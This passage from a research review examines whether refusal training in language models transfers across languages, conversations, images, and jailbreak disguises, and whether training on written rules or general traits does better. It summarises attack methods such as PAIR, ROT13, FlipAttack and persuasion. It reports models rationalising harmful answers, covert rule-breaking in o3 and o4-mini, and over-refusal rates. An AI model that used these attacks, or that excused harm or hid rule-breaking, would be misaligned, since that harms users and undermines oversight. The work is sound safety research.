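| French | 1.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% (Italian) |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% | 16.3% (Latvian) |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% | 19.6% (Latvian) |
| Italian | 4.7% | 11.4% | 25.8% (Latvian) |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% | 26.6% (English) |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% | 35.0% (English) |

Some refusal transferred from every language, but far more from English than from Latvian. Training in English even led to slightly more refusal in Latvian than training in Latvian did. The runs started from the same model and used similar amounts of data, so the difference must come from the languages. Refusal seems to transfer best from languages the model already knows well, although less transferred from Italian than that would predict.

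Krasnodębska and colleagues also conclude that refusal transfers better between related languages, but the evidence is mixed. A model trained on Slovak had its lowest compliance rate in Czech, at 4.6%. But a model trained on Latvian complied more often in Lithuanian, Latvian's closest living relative, than in German (18.0% versus 11.3%).

A larger model didn't transfer refusal more reliably. After English-only training, compliance in the six lower-resource languages averaged 3.3% for the 8B model and 9.1% for the 70B model, and the 70B model reached 19.8% in Slovenian. One possible reason is that the 8B model often switched to English when it replied, so it could reuse the refusals it had learned in English. The share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. This explanation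 is untested, and two models are too few to establish an effect of size.

When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the larger model on six high-resource languages instead of English alone, its average compliance in the six held-out languages fell from 9.1% to 5.2%. The 8B model did not improve (3.3% to 3.9%). Training on all the languages except English left compliance in English at about 2.5% for both models, compared with 35.0% for the 8B model trained only on Latvian. But these mixtures also contained more examples, so isolating the effect of variety would require spreading a fixed number of examples over more languages.

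The starting model also matters. After fine-tuning on the same MSafeTemp data, compliance in Zulu was 9.7% for Apertus and 3.2% for Olmo. Disabling refusal may also leave much of the earlier training in place. If so, a little English data could restore refusals that Llama had already learned in other languages, and RefusEU would overstate how far refusal transfers from English to a language with no refusal training.

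Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model that combined RefusEU training with an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B. It complied with 0.0% of harmful requests, down from 4.3%, in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are far from RefusEU's European languages. However, every preferred reply in RefusEU is a refusal, and the dataset has no harmless counterparts to its harmful prompts. A model that had simply learned to refuse most things would do equally well on this test.

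### From single messages to conversations

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, report that safety scores fall by 40 to 50 points when models trained on single messages face conversations. They compared several training methods on models that accept images and text. A judge model scored each reply. A single reply passed if it got the top safety score of 3, while a conversation needed an average of at least 2.8 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness. These are the safety pass rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

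| Training | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| TIS (single-turn) | 82.5% | 36.7% |
| SPA-VL (single-turn) | 77.1% | 37.3% |
| SaFeR-VLM (single-turn) | 74.5% | 55.2% |
| SaFeR-Steer (multi-turn) | 87.9% | 64.9% |

The 46-point drop for TIS doesn't measure failed transfer, because the conversations are harder than the single messages and the pass marks differ. The model without added training also drops by 32 points, and the model with multi-turn training drops by 23. Each method's gain over the original model is a better measure of transfer. TIS gained 26 points on single messages and 12 on conversations, so it transferred partially. SaFeR-VLM gained more on conversations (31 points) than on single messages (18), although it also used single-turn training.

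A more closely controlled comparison used the smaller 3B model, which passed 12.6% of conversations before this training. Supervised fine-tuning on single messages raised the pass rate to 21.8%, and fine-tuning on conversations raised it to 41.6%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 17.1% for the model trained on single messages and raised it to 55.5% for the model trained on conversations. The training conversations average more than six turns, so they may have provided many more replies to learn from, in addition to differing in form from single messages.

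In SaFeR-Steer's reinforcement learning, a second model plays the user and adapts its next message to the trained model's last reply. It also scores each reply, and the reward for a conversation is

*R* = *λ* × (lowest score) + (1 − *λ*) × (average score).

Four replies scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.7. If *λ* is one half, the reward is only 0.4, so the bad reply lowers the reward more than it lowers the average. But the initial supervised examples contributed far more than this reward. Removing them lowered performance by 31 points, while removing the reward rule lowered it by 4.5.

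SaFeR-Steer also did best on single messages, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that multi-turn training transfers in both directions. But its training conversations range from one to ten turns, so single messages weren't strictly held out.

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for multi-turn training. Its method, TAD-Align, first teaches the model to refuse using about 500 single-message examples, then applies reinforcement learning on conversations averaging four turns, giving more weight to turns where the model's sampled replies vary in safety. On eight-turn conversations, TAD-Align lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's compliance from 48.9% to 28.1%. Training on SPA-VL's single-turn data lowered it almost as much, to 30.9%.

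But in another model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, SPA-VL's single-turn training raised over-refusal on one set of harmless prompts from 8.5% to 17.5%, while TAD-Align lowered it to 7.5%. If Qwen reacted similarly, some of SPA-VL's apparent transfer to conversations was a general increase in refusals.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, provide the strongest evidence that single-turn data can be enough. They trained five text models on just 400 harmful requests, each with a safe reply and a rejected one, and no conversations. Seven multi-turn tests followed, in five of which another model adapted its messages to the replies. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation was harmful, which inflates all the rates. These are the averages across the seven tests, partly calculated from the separate results:

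| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 58.7% | 59.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 27.3% |

Ordinary training on the 400 examples hardly transferred, which fits the weak single-turn results in SaFeR-Steer. TRACE used the same examples and cut compliance by about half, so a lack of multi-turn examples can't be the whole reason that ordinary methods fail on conversations.

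TRACE differs from ordinary training in how it weights the tokens in a reply. It compares the original model with a copy whose refusal has been disabled. For each token in a safe reply, the score *r* is the log-probability under the original model minus the log-probability under the copy, so tokens typical of refusal score highly. TRACE then passes some of the credit back to earlier tokens:

*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *λG*ⱼ₊₁.

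For example, if the three words in the reply "I cannot help" had scores of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4, and *λ* were one half, their totals would be 1.3, 2.2 and 0.4. "I" would get much more credit than its own score alone would give, because it leads to a refusal. In harmful replies, TRACE identifies the tokens whose probability has risen most during training and lowers the probability of both those tokens and their likely substitutes. A third component limits how much each update can change the model.

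Passing credit back seems important. Without it (*λ* = 0), Llama's average compliance was 43.6% instead of 27.1%. Passing back too much was nearly as bad, with average compliance of 40.3% at *λ* = 0.9.

TRACE raised Llama's over-refusal on XSTest from 5.5% to 17.2%, which could reflect greater caution in general. But caution alone can't explain the gap Li and colleagues found between a milder setting of TRACE and W-DOOR, an earlier method trained on the same examples. The two refused similar shares of harmless prompts (12.2% for TRACE and 11.8% for W-DOOR), but TRACE complied in 31.3% of the multi-turn attacks, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR.

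Even so, the strongest adaptive test succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B 76.7% of the time after TRACE. The starting figures for the larger Qwen-3.5-27B match those for Llama-3.1-8B to the second decimal place in all seven tests, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they can't be used to measure how much Qwen-3.5-27B improved.

Under certain assumptions, Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the trained model's risk in conversations. In their result,

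new risk ≤ [1 − *ρ*(1 − *e*^(2*ε* − Δ))] × *B* + *L*.

*B* is the original model's risk, measured in the situations that arise in the trained model's conversations. *ρ* is the share of that risk with a counterpart in the training data, Δ is how strongly training suppressed harmful tokens there, *ε* is how much the risk can differ between a training example and its counterpart in a conversation, and *L* is any added risk elsewhere. If *ρ* is 0.8, Δ is 2, *ε* is 0.25 and *L* is zero, the bound is about 38% of *B*. If *ε* is 1 instead, the bound is the whole of *B*. The bound therefore depends partly on how closely a conversation resembles its single-turn counterpart, which was the original question about transfer. Even a low bound doesn't prove that training reduced risk, because different situations would arise in the original model's own conversations.

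### From text to images

The language model processes encoded images along with text, so training it not to give harmful answers to text might protect against harmful images too. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* using unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs. They changed only the language model, not the image encoder.

The training objective has three parts. The first makes known harmful replies less likely, the second makes a refusal more likely, and the third keeps replies to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. The second part is ordinary refusal training, so the model may still have its harmful knowledge even though the method is called "unlearning".

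These are the compliance rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by LlamaGuard, a safety classifier. Each image test combines text with pictures.

| Training data | New text requests | First image test | Second image test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Text only, unlearning | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| One type of image attack, unlearning | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| One type of image attack, refusals only | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
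| Varied image attacks, refusals only | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text-only training worked as well on images as training on varied images, and better than training on one type of image. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal data offers no benefit and can take up to six times as much computing. Their claim of no benefit is too strong, because their multimodal unlearning used only one type of image attack. Comparing the two refusal-only runs suggests that more varied image attacks would have improved it.

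Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the text-only experiment and also ran the reverse, training on images and testing on text. They used three models that combine images and text in different ways. After text training, compliance with harmful pictures was as low as 0.4%. After image training, compliance with harmful text was 13.9% in the LLaVA model. Transfer also depended on how each model combined images and text.

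The figure was higher for pictures of words than for other pictures. When Balaji and colleagues put the harmful instruction into an image as printed text, they recovered up to 58% to 69% of the behaviour that training had suppressed. This is odd, because printed words are closer to the training data than a photograph is. Perhaps these older models often fail to work out a harmful request from a photograph, so they had less to refuse. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten newer models and found the opposite pattern. Printed words reduced refusal only slightly, while harmful pictures reduced it more.

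Balaji and colleagues then found a fix that needed no training on the missing modality. They estimated which parts of the model most influenced transfer and applied the unlearning only to those. This reduced compliance with harmful text after image training from 13.9% to 1.4% and, in one comparison, compliance with printed words from 19.2% to zero. Choosing the parts still requires a small set of examples in the missing modality, so a developer must know which modality to protect.

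### From one disguise to another

The past-tense repair transferred from 50 requests to 50 others in the same tense. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, show how different the result can be when the form changes as well. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Liang and colleagues trained such models against three jailbreak methods, FlipAttack, DeepInception and Persuasion, which change a request's surface in different ways. They trained on one method at a time or on all three. These are the shares of replies that were harmless, so higher is better:

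| Model and training | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, before training | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| OLMoE, FlipAttack only | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| OLMoE, DeepInception only | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| OLMoE, Persuasion only | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| OLMoE, all three | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B, FlipAttack only | 100% | 50% | 18% |
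| Qwen3-30B, DeepInception only | 2% | 100% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B, Persuasion only | 0% | 6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, all three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Results on unseen methods did not improve consistently, although Liang and colleagues say they did. For OLMoE, four of the six results on held-out methods got worse and the other two improved a lot. The average over the six rose only from 27% to 32% for OLMoE and from 6% to 16% for Qwen3. Training on one method can therefore help with another, but the benefit often ran in only one direction. Training OLMoE on Persuasion helped with DeepInception, for example, but training it on DeepInception didn't help with Persuasion.

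The model trained on all three methods looks nearly perfect because the test used new requests but the same three methods. On requests from a separate collection, again in the three trained forms, 87% to 99% of its replies were harmless. Multi-turn attacks tested a new form. On a fixed set of human-written conversations, 68% of replies were harmless for OLMoE and 76% for Qwen3. Against an adaptive attacker, a version with added training for conversations reached only 45% to 55%, up from 20%. The mixture helped against attacks outside its three methods, but much less than against the methods it included.

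When training covered all three, over-refusal rose from 17% to 24% for OLMoE and from 5% to 24% for Qwen3. Updating every part of Qwen3 led to over-refusal of 50% to 97%. Liang and colleagues avoided this by updating only the experts that successful jailbreaks activated more often than plain requests did. They then trained the router to send the disguised requests along the same routes as the plain ones.

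They also found a possible reason why ordinary fine-tuning can fail on new inputs. When they forced a fully fine-tuned OLMoE to use its original routes, the share of harmless replies fell from at least 99% to between 54% and 61%. Much of the training had evidently rerouted disguised requests to other experts without correcting the ones that gave harmful answers. With the targeted method, the share stayed at 94% or above. But that method also transferred poorly between single disguises, so routing can't be the main reason for the poor transfer.

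### Which features remain untested

The table lists one or two results from each experiment whose training data left out the tested form. The figures aren't comparable across rows, because the models, requests and scoring differ.

| Study and model | Trained on | Held out | Result on held-out inputs | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 languages | 16 languages | Compliance 16.0% → 2.1% | GSM8K 84.0% → 68.5% |
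| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 8B | English | 11 languages | Compliance 58.0% → 2.7% | Many replies in the wrong language |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, Llama 8B | Latvian | 11 languages | Compliance 59.9% → 22.0% | No general-knowledge score given |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Single messages | Conversations | Pass rate 12.6% → 21.8% | None in helpfulness, which rose |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SPA-VL | Single messages | Eight-turn conversations | Compliance 48.9% → 30.9% | Over-refusal doubled in another model |
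| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | Single messages | Conversations | Compliance 59.9% → 58.9% | Small change in general knowledge |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE | Single messages | Conversations | Compliance 59.9% → 27.1% | Over-refusal 5.5% → 17.2% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text | Images with text | Compliance 75.7% → 7.5% | Little loss of general ability |
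| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | One disguise | Two other disguises | Harmless replies 6% → 16% | Over-refusal 5% → 9–16% |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of length, because the conversations also add new content. A direct test would train the model on short requests, then pad new requests with up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated text and check that the model can still do harmless tasks of the same length.

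The evidence on encodings is only indirect. It comes from Liang and colleagues' disguises and from Long and colleagues' finding that transfer failed between altered forms of language. For speech, the equivalent of the text-to-image experiment would be to train on text and test on recordings.

Tool use is the most important gap because refusal drops so much there. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* held out some wordings and kinds of limit, but its training tasks already involved tools. None of these studies trained a model to refuse in chat, gave it only harmless practice with tools, and then measured whether it refused harmful tool-using tasks.

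Experiments that leave out combinations of features are missing too. An experiment could train a model to refuse harmful requests in Swahili text and in images of English text, then test it on images of Swahili text. The model would have seen both Swahili and images of text in training, so a failure would have to come from the interaction between them.

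## Training on written rules or general traits

Every experiment on held-out inputs taught refusal through examples, each in a particular form, such as one language or encoding. A written rule like "Don't help anyone build a weapon" covers requests in Swahili or Base64 without mentioning either. Developers could perhaps teach the model the rule instead of training on examples in many forms, and let it work out which requests the rule covers.

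### The argument for rules

This is the strongest case against sampling every feature, and reasoning models make it plausible. Such a model can restate any unfamiliar request in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before replying), for example by decoding an encoded request into plain English, and then compare the restatement with the rule. It could therefore judge requests in every language and encoding in the form it handles best. Wei and colleagues worried that models would gain new abilities that safety training didn't cover, but if this argument is right, each new ability also lets the model apply its rules to more kinds of input.

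The argument needs four steps to work. The model must decode the input, recognize the harm, recall the rule and act on it. Let *d* be the probability that it decodes a harmful request, and let *h*, *r* and *a* be the probabilities of the later steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose that a model can't answer what it can't decode, and that a slip at any later step produces a harmful answer. Then

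P(harmful answer) = *d*(1 − *hra*).

With *h*, *r* and *a* all at 95%, the model answers 14% of the harmful requests it can decode. If it can decode only half of the requests in some encoding, it answers 7% of them, and this rises to 14% once a later version can decode them all. Better decoding therefore makes the model less safe unless the other three steps also work reliably in the new form.

### Deliberative alignment

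OpenAI applied the argument to its o-series reasoning models and announced the method in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). In the accompanying paper, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) attribute many safety failures to ordinary training, which requires models to reply immediately and to infer the standards from labelled examples. Some earlier methods also started from written rules, but used them only to label the training data, without giving the model the text of the rules.

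Deliberative alignment has four stages:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. It takes prompts sorted by type of harm, puts the rules for that type in the system prompt, and has the model reason and reply. The reasoning refers to the rules. A judge model that also has the rules filters out poor samples.
3. It deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and replies. The model now has to supply the rules from memory, so it learns what they are as well as how to apply them.
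4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the rules scores the results.

People write the rules but none of the replies. Guan and colleagues tested the training stages separately and found that supervised fine-tuning gave the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, while reinforcement learning refined that reasoning.

OpenAI's published sample illustrates all four steps of the argument. A user sends o1 a request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and tells it not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, reviews the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. A single chosen sample shows that the process can work, but not how often.

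In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 did better both at refusing jailbreaks and at answering the harmless prompts in XSTest, so greater caution can't explain the result. OpenAI also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the safety training, but its announcement gives no figures for this. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o couldn't show whether the safety training caused such generalization, because the two models differ in much more than that training.

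Outside tests soon found limits. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found o1 safer overall but still vulnerable to requests encoded as mathematics. When o1 gave a harmful answer to an encoded request, it had evidently decoded the request, so the failure came at a later step. Some of the o1 models' failures on past-tense requests came at the last step, acting on the rule. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the test jailbreaks against models without deliberative alignment, and he expected new ones to target the chain of thought.

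OpenAI built GPT-5's safety training on this approach. Researchers also used it to train o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as lying or hiding that they had broken rules. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, covert behavior fell substantially but did not disappear across 26 out-of-distribution evaluations, and later training for capabilities eroded the gains. Those evaluations tested how the models applied the rules in new situations, not how they handled familiar requests in new forms.

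### The same requests with and without reasoning

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, ran a more controlled test on open models. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.1 models on 5,000 harmful instructions and 30,000 ordinary ones. In one version the reply to each harmful instruction was a plain refusal. In the other, GPT-4o had reasoned its way to a refusal while following written guidelines, which the researchers then deleted from the prompt, much as OpenAI does. These are the compliance rates:

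| Test | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

Both versions used the same harmful instructions in plain form, so the added reasoning must account for the difference. This is good evidence that transfer depends on the form of the reply as well as the form of the request. It is little evidence about decoding, because Self Cipher, despite its name, leaves the request in readable text. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, which don't measure over-refusal.

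Wang and colleagues then tested parts of the guidelines separately, using a smaller training set. Training with step-by-step reasoning alone gave 2.5% compliance on Self Cipher, compared with 50.0% after training on plain refusals. On Jailbreak Chat, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the same reasoning barely reduced compliance (30.0%, compared with 31.5%). Compliance there fell to 11.0% when the model also had to reflect on its reasoning and score its safety, and to 4.5% when it also had to base its final reply on that score. Without the requirement to use the score, one model gave its own draft the worst possible score and still sent a harmful answer. It seems that plain refusal training failed on Self Cipher because the model didn't recognize harmful requests, while many of the Jailbreak Chat failures happened because the model didn't act on the harm it had recognized.

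The guidelines described how to reason and didn't list forbidden subjects, so the models had to rely on what they already knew about harm, which Wang and colleagues argue was a lot. When the researchers took the best of up to 128 replies from a model trained on plain refusals, compliance fell by an average of 60% on the unfamiliar attacks. This is the reverse of the 20-attempt problem in the past-tense study, because here more attempts make a refusal more likely to appear. A model that refuses only 5% of the time will produce at least one refusal in 64 tries about 96% of the time. The result therefore shows that the model could refuse, but not that it understood the request.

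PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request, succeeded against the 70B reasoning model 58% of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful prompts set up imaginary roles or scenarios. When they put a guideline about roles in front of each query, the rate fell to 4%. For the model trained on plain refusals, the same guideline lowered the rate only from 94% to 84%. A new rule can therefore help without retraining, but it helped much more in the model that had learned to use rules. The researchers also had to see the failures before they could write the rule, so they still needed to know which form to cover.

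*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) raises doubts about the recall step. In its experiments, giving models a list of explicit rules led them to match requests against the list. They became less helpful with harmless prompts and remained vulnerable to hazards that the list left out. Reinforcement learning on varied cases generalized better than a fixed list, but developers still have to decide which cases to sample.

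Training a model's internal representations directly can also produce transfer. Wang and colleagues compared their reasoning method with two methods of this kind, starting all three from the same Llama-3-8B chat model. The reasoning method reduced compliance to 6% for past-tense requests and 26% for requests that used persuasion. The other two methods both reduced it to 2% for past-tense requests, and to 4% and 2% for persuasion.

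### Safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer

Reasoning models give more harmful answers when the prompt is not in English, even though they often still reason in English. If that reasoning turned every request into plain English, the prompt's language should not matter. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why it does in Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, using the requests that Deng and colleagues translated in 2023.

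They first replaced each model's chain of thought for a translated request with the one it wrote for the English version. Qwen's average compliance in six languages went from 16.1% to 16.0%, still above its English rate of 11.8%. Gemma's fell from 8.4% to 8.0%, compared with 4.8% in English. Both models still answered more harmful requests outside English when given the same reasoning, so the gap between languages arises mostly after the reasoning, when the models turn it into an answer.

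In Nepali, 27.6% of Qwen's replies were harmful, but only 6.7% of all its replies were harmful after reasoning that a judge had rated safe. So in about three quarters of the failures, the reasoning had already gone wrong. For Gemma, harmful answers after safe reasoning made up roughly half to two thirds of the failures, depending on the language. Qwen would therefore benefit more from getting better at recognizing harm, and Gemma from acting on what it recognizes.

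The repair, ACTR, has two parts. Zhang and colleagues ranked small units of the model's attention weights by how much they affected the reply, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They selected the units that ranked in the top 3% only with reasoning on. Disabling these units raised Qwen's average compliance from 15.5% to 31.1%, while disabling the same number of random units raised it to 15.9%.

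They then trained only the selected units with reinforcement learning. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with the reasoning and 0 if it didn't, so a harmful answer would earn the full reward if the reasoning favored answering. The method therefore directly trains the model to act on its reasoning, and depends on that reasoning being mostly sound already.

The training prompts were jailbreak requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. The training did not include the languages in the last four rows of the table.

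| Language | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six trained languages and English | 15.5% → 1.6% | 7.9% → 1.7% |
| Swahili | 62.9% → 1.3% | 8.3% → 3.5% |
| Javanese | 12.7% → 0.6% | 10.8% → 8.6% |
| Bulgarian | 11.8% → 1.0% | 10.8% → 5.4% |
| Vietnamese | 6.7% → 2.2% | 7.6% → 5.1% |

Transfer was essentially complete for Qwen. Its compliance fell by 89% in the first row and by 95% in the held-out languages, or 88% without Swahili. Gemma's compliance fell by 78% in the first row and by 40% in the held-out languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models learned safe behavior that doesn't depend on language, which fits Qwen but overstates the result for Gemma.

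The choice of units mainly affected over-refusal. Training random units lowered compliance nearly as much as training the selected ones, to 1.9% for both models. But the share of XSTest's harmless requests that Qwen refused rose from 4.4% to 52.0% with random units, compared with 6.4% with the selected ones. Gemma's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 46.8% with random units and didn't change with the selected ones. Zhang and colleagues give one over-refusal figure per model, so some of the drop in compliance in the held-out languages could still come from over-refusal that occurs only in those languages.

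Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on Swahili in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). Qwen3-8B's compliance was 94.9% before training, 96.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.9% after DPO. The starting rate is 32 points higher than Zhang and colleagues found for the same model on the same benchmark, so the two teams must have run or scored the test differently. The model answered only 10% to 22% of requests in seven other languages, so it may have a problem with Swahili that isn't about safety.

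BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* proposes translating the reasoning in the training data as well as the prompts. Otherwise, a model that learned to reason about safety in English may have to do so in another language with real users. This explanation is an interpretation of the results, not a proof. Translating the reasoning would also require sampling languages again, which training on rules was supposed to make unnecessary.

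### Unsafe behavior that survives the training

Even in English, learning to reason about rules doesn't remove what a model learned before. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to imitate deliberative alignment examples from larger reasoning models. Using a larger or safer teacher didn't reliably make the small models safer.

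Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. In a significant fraction of the cases where a student model's single reply was harmful, more than half of the eight were safe. The harmful replies usually contained safety reasoning, so the students had learned the procedure but did not always follow it through. Testing each prompt only once would not have shown how unstable their refusals were.

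The harmful replies also resembled the original model's behavior more closely. The researchers fed each reply to the student and to the same model before this training, and compared the two models' internal vectors at the last token, *u* and *v*, by their cosine similarity:

(*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Similarity was higher for harmful replies, which Pathmanathan and Huang take as a sign that the harmful behavior comes from the original model. A simpler explanation is that the training taught new refusals, so replies that contain a refusal should show the biggest change regardless of where the harmful replies come from.

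The measure is useful either way. Choosing the least similar of eight replies cut compliance by an average of 28% to 35% on three jailbreak benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% in student models that had also undergone reinforcement learning. In students that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, it also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MMLU. The persistence may be weaker in OpenAI's models, which are far larger and can learn from their own reasoning instead of a teacher's.

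Later training can also lead a model to reason its way around the rules. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training in mathematics or code, reasoning models justified giving harmful answers, for example by assuming that the user had a good purpose. In these cases the model can decode the request and may well have learned the rule, but it uses its reasoning to excuse the harm.

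### Traits in place of rules

Developers could go further and train general traits, such as honesty and concern for people's welfare, in the hope that a model with good traits needs fewer rules. Two OpenAI studies from 2026 tested how far this kind of training generalizes and got very different results. They are *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) and *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, where midtraining means extra training on documents between pretraining and the later stages.

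| | Trait training | Alignment midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Realistic conversations that test a trait under pressure | 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose well |
| What the model does | Replies, and earns rewards for showing the trait | Predicts the text |
| Timing | Mixed into reinforcement learning, as a small share of the data | Before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks |
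| Comparison | Same starting model and amount of computing, no trait data | No added documents, or documents about AIs that choose badly |

Trait training improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, harmful advice and cheating on tasks. Many of these evaluations probably overlap, so the 44 improvements aren't all independent. The runs that left out whole subjects are more informative. A model trained on traits only in health conversations improved on tests of deception and cheating outside health, and a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

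The effect of midtraining weakened as the tests became less like the training documents. On multiple-choice questions similar to the scenarios in the documents, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored best and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. In chat, the two kinds of document mostly led to similar scores, both at or above the score with no added documents. The documents about badly behaved AIs gave the better result on one chat benchmark, perhaps because any text on the subject makes it more salient to the model. On agentic tests, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

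These results are some evidence that models learn more from practicing good behavior than from reading about it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

The midtrained models went through full reasoning training afterwards, which could have erased the effect, while the trait data was part of the last stage. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few. It deliberately left out safety training so that nothing else would affect the scores, and midtraining might do more when combined with that training.

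Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the trait training by fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice. Outside health, this damaged the model much less than it damaged a comparison model. But the comparison model hadn't been trained with any reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

Both studies test generalization to new subjects or kinds of task, but neither reports a test that changes only the language or encoding of a request. They therefore provide evidence about whether a model acts well once it understands a situation, but little about whether it can understand a request in another language or encoding. The closest test used prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona. Trait training made these prompts less effective, while prompts for helpful personas worked as well as before. Unlike a translated request, however,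 a harmful persona prompt openly pushes the model to behave badly, and it may be easier to recognize.

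## What internal activations show about failed transfer

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. A chain of thought sometimes shows which happened, but many models reply without writing one. Researchers can instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

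### The harmfulness direction

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually take the vector *h*(*x*) at the end of a prompt *x*, just before the reply begins. They average these vectors over a set of harmful prompts (*μ*_H) and a set of harmless ones (*μ*_N). The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1:

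*v* = (*μ*_H − *μ*_N) / |*μ*_H − *μ*_N|.

A prompt's harmfulness score is *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*, which measures how far its vector lies in that direction.

Here is an invented example with only two numbers per vector. English harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. On average, it would then refuse harmful prompts in English but not in languages A and B:

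| | Harmful average and score | Harmless average and score | Threshold that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 5), 6.4 | (1, 1), 1.4 | 4 |
| Language A | (2, 2.5), 3.2 | (0, 0.5), 0.4 | 2 |
| Language B | (1, 1.5), 1.8 | (1, 1.5), 1.8 | None |

In language A the scores have shifted downward but still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, while in language B the direction carries no information about harm. The two cases differ in AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a model can have an AUC near 1 in a language where it never refuses.

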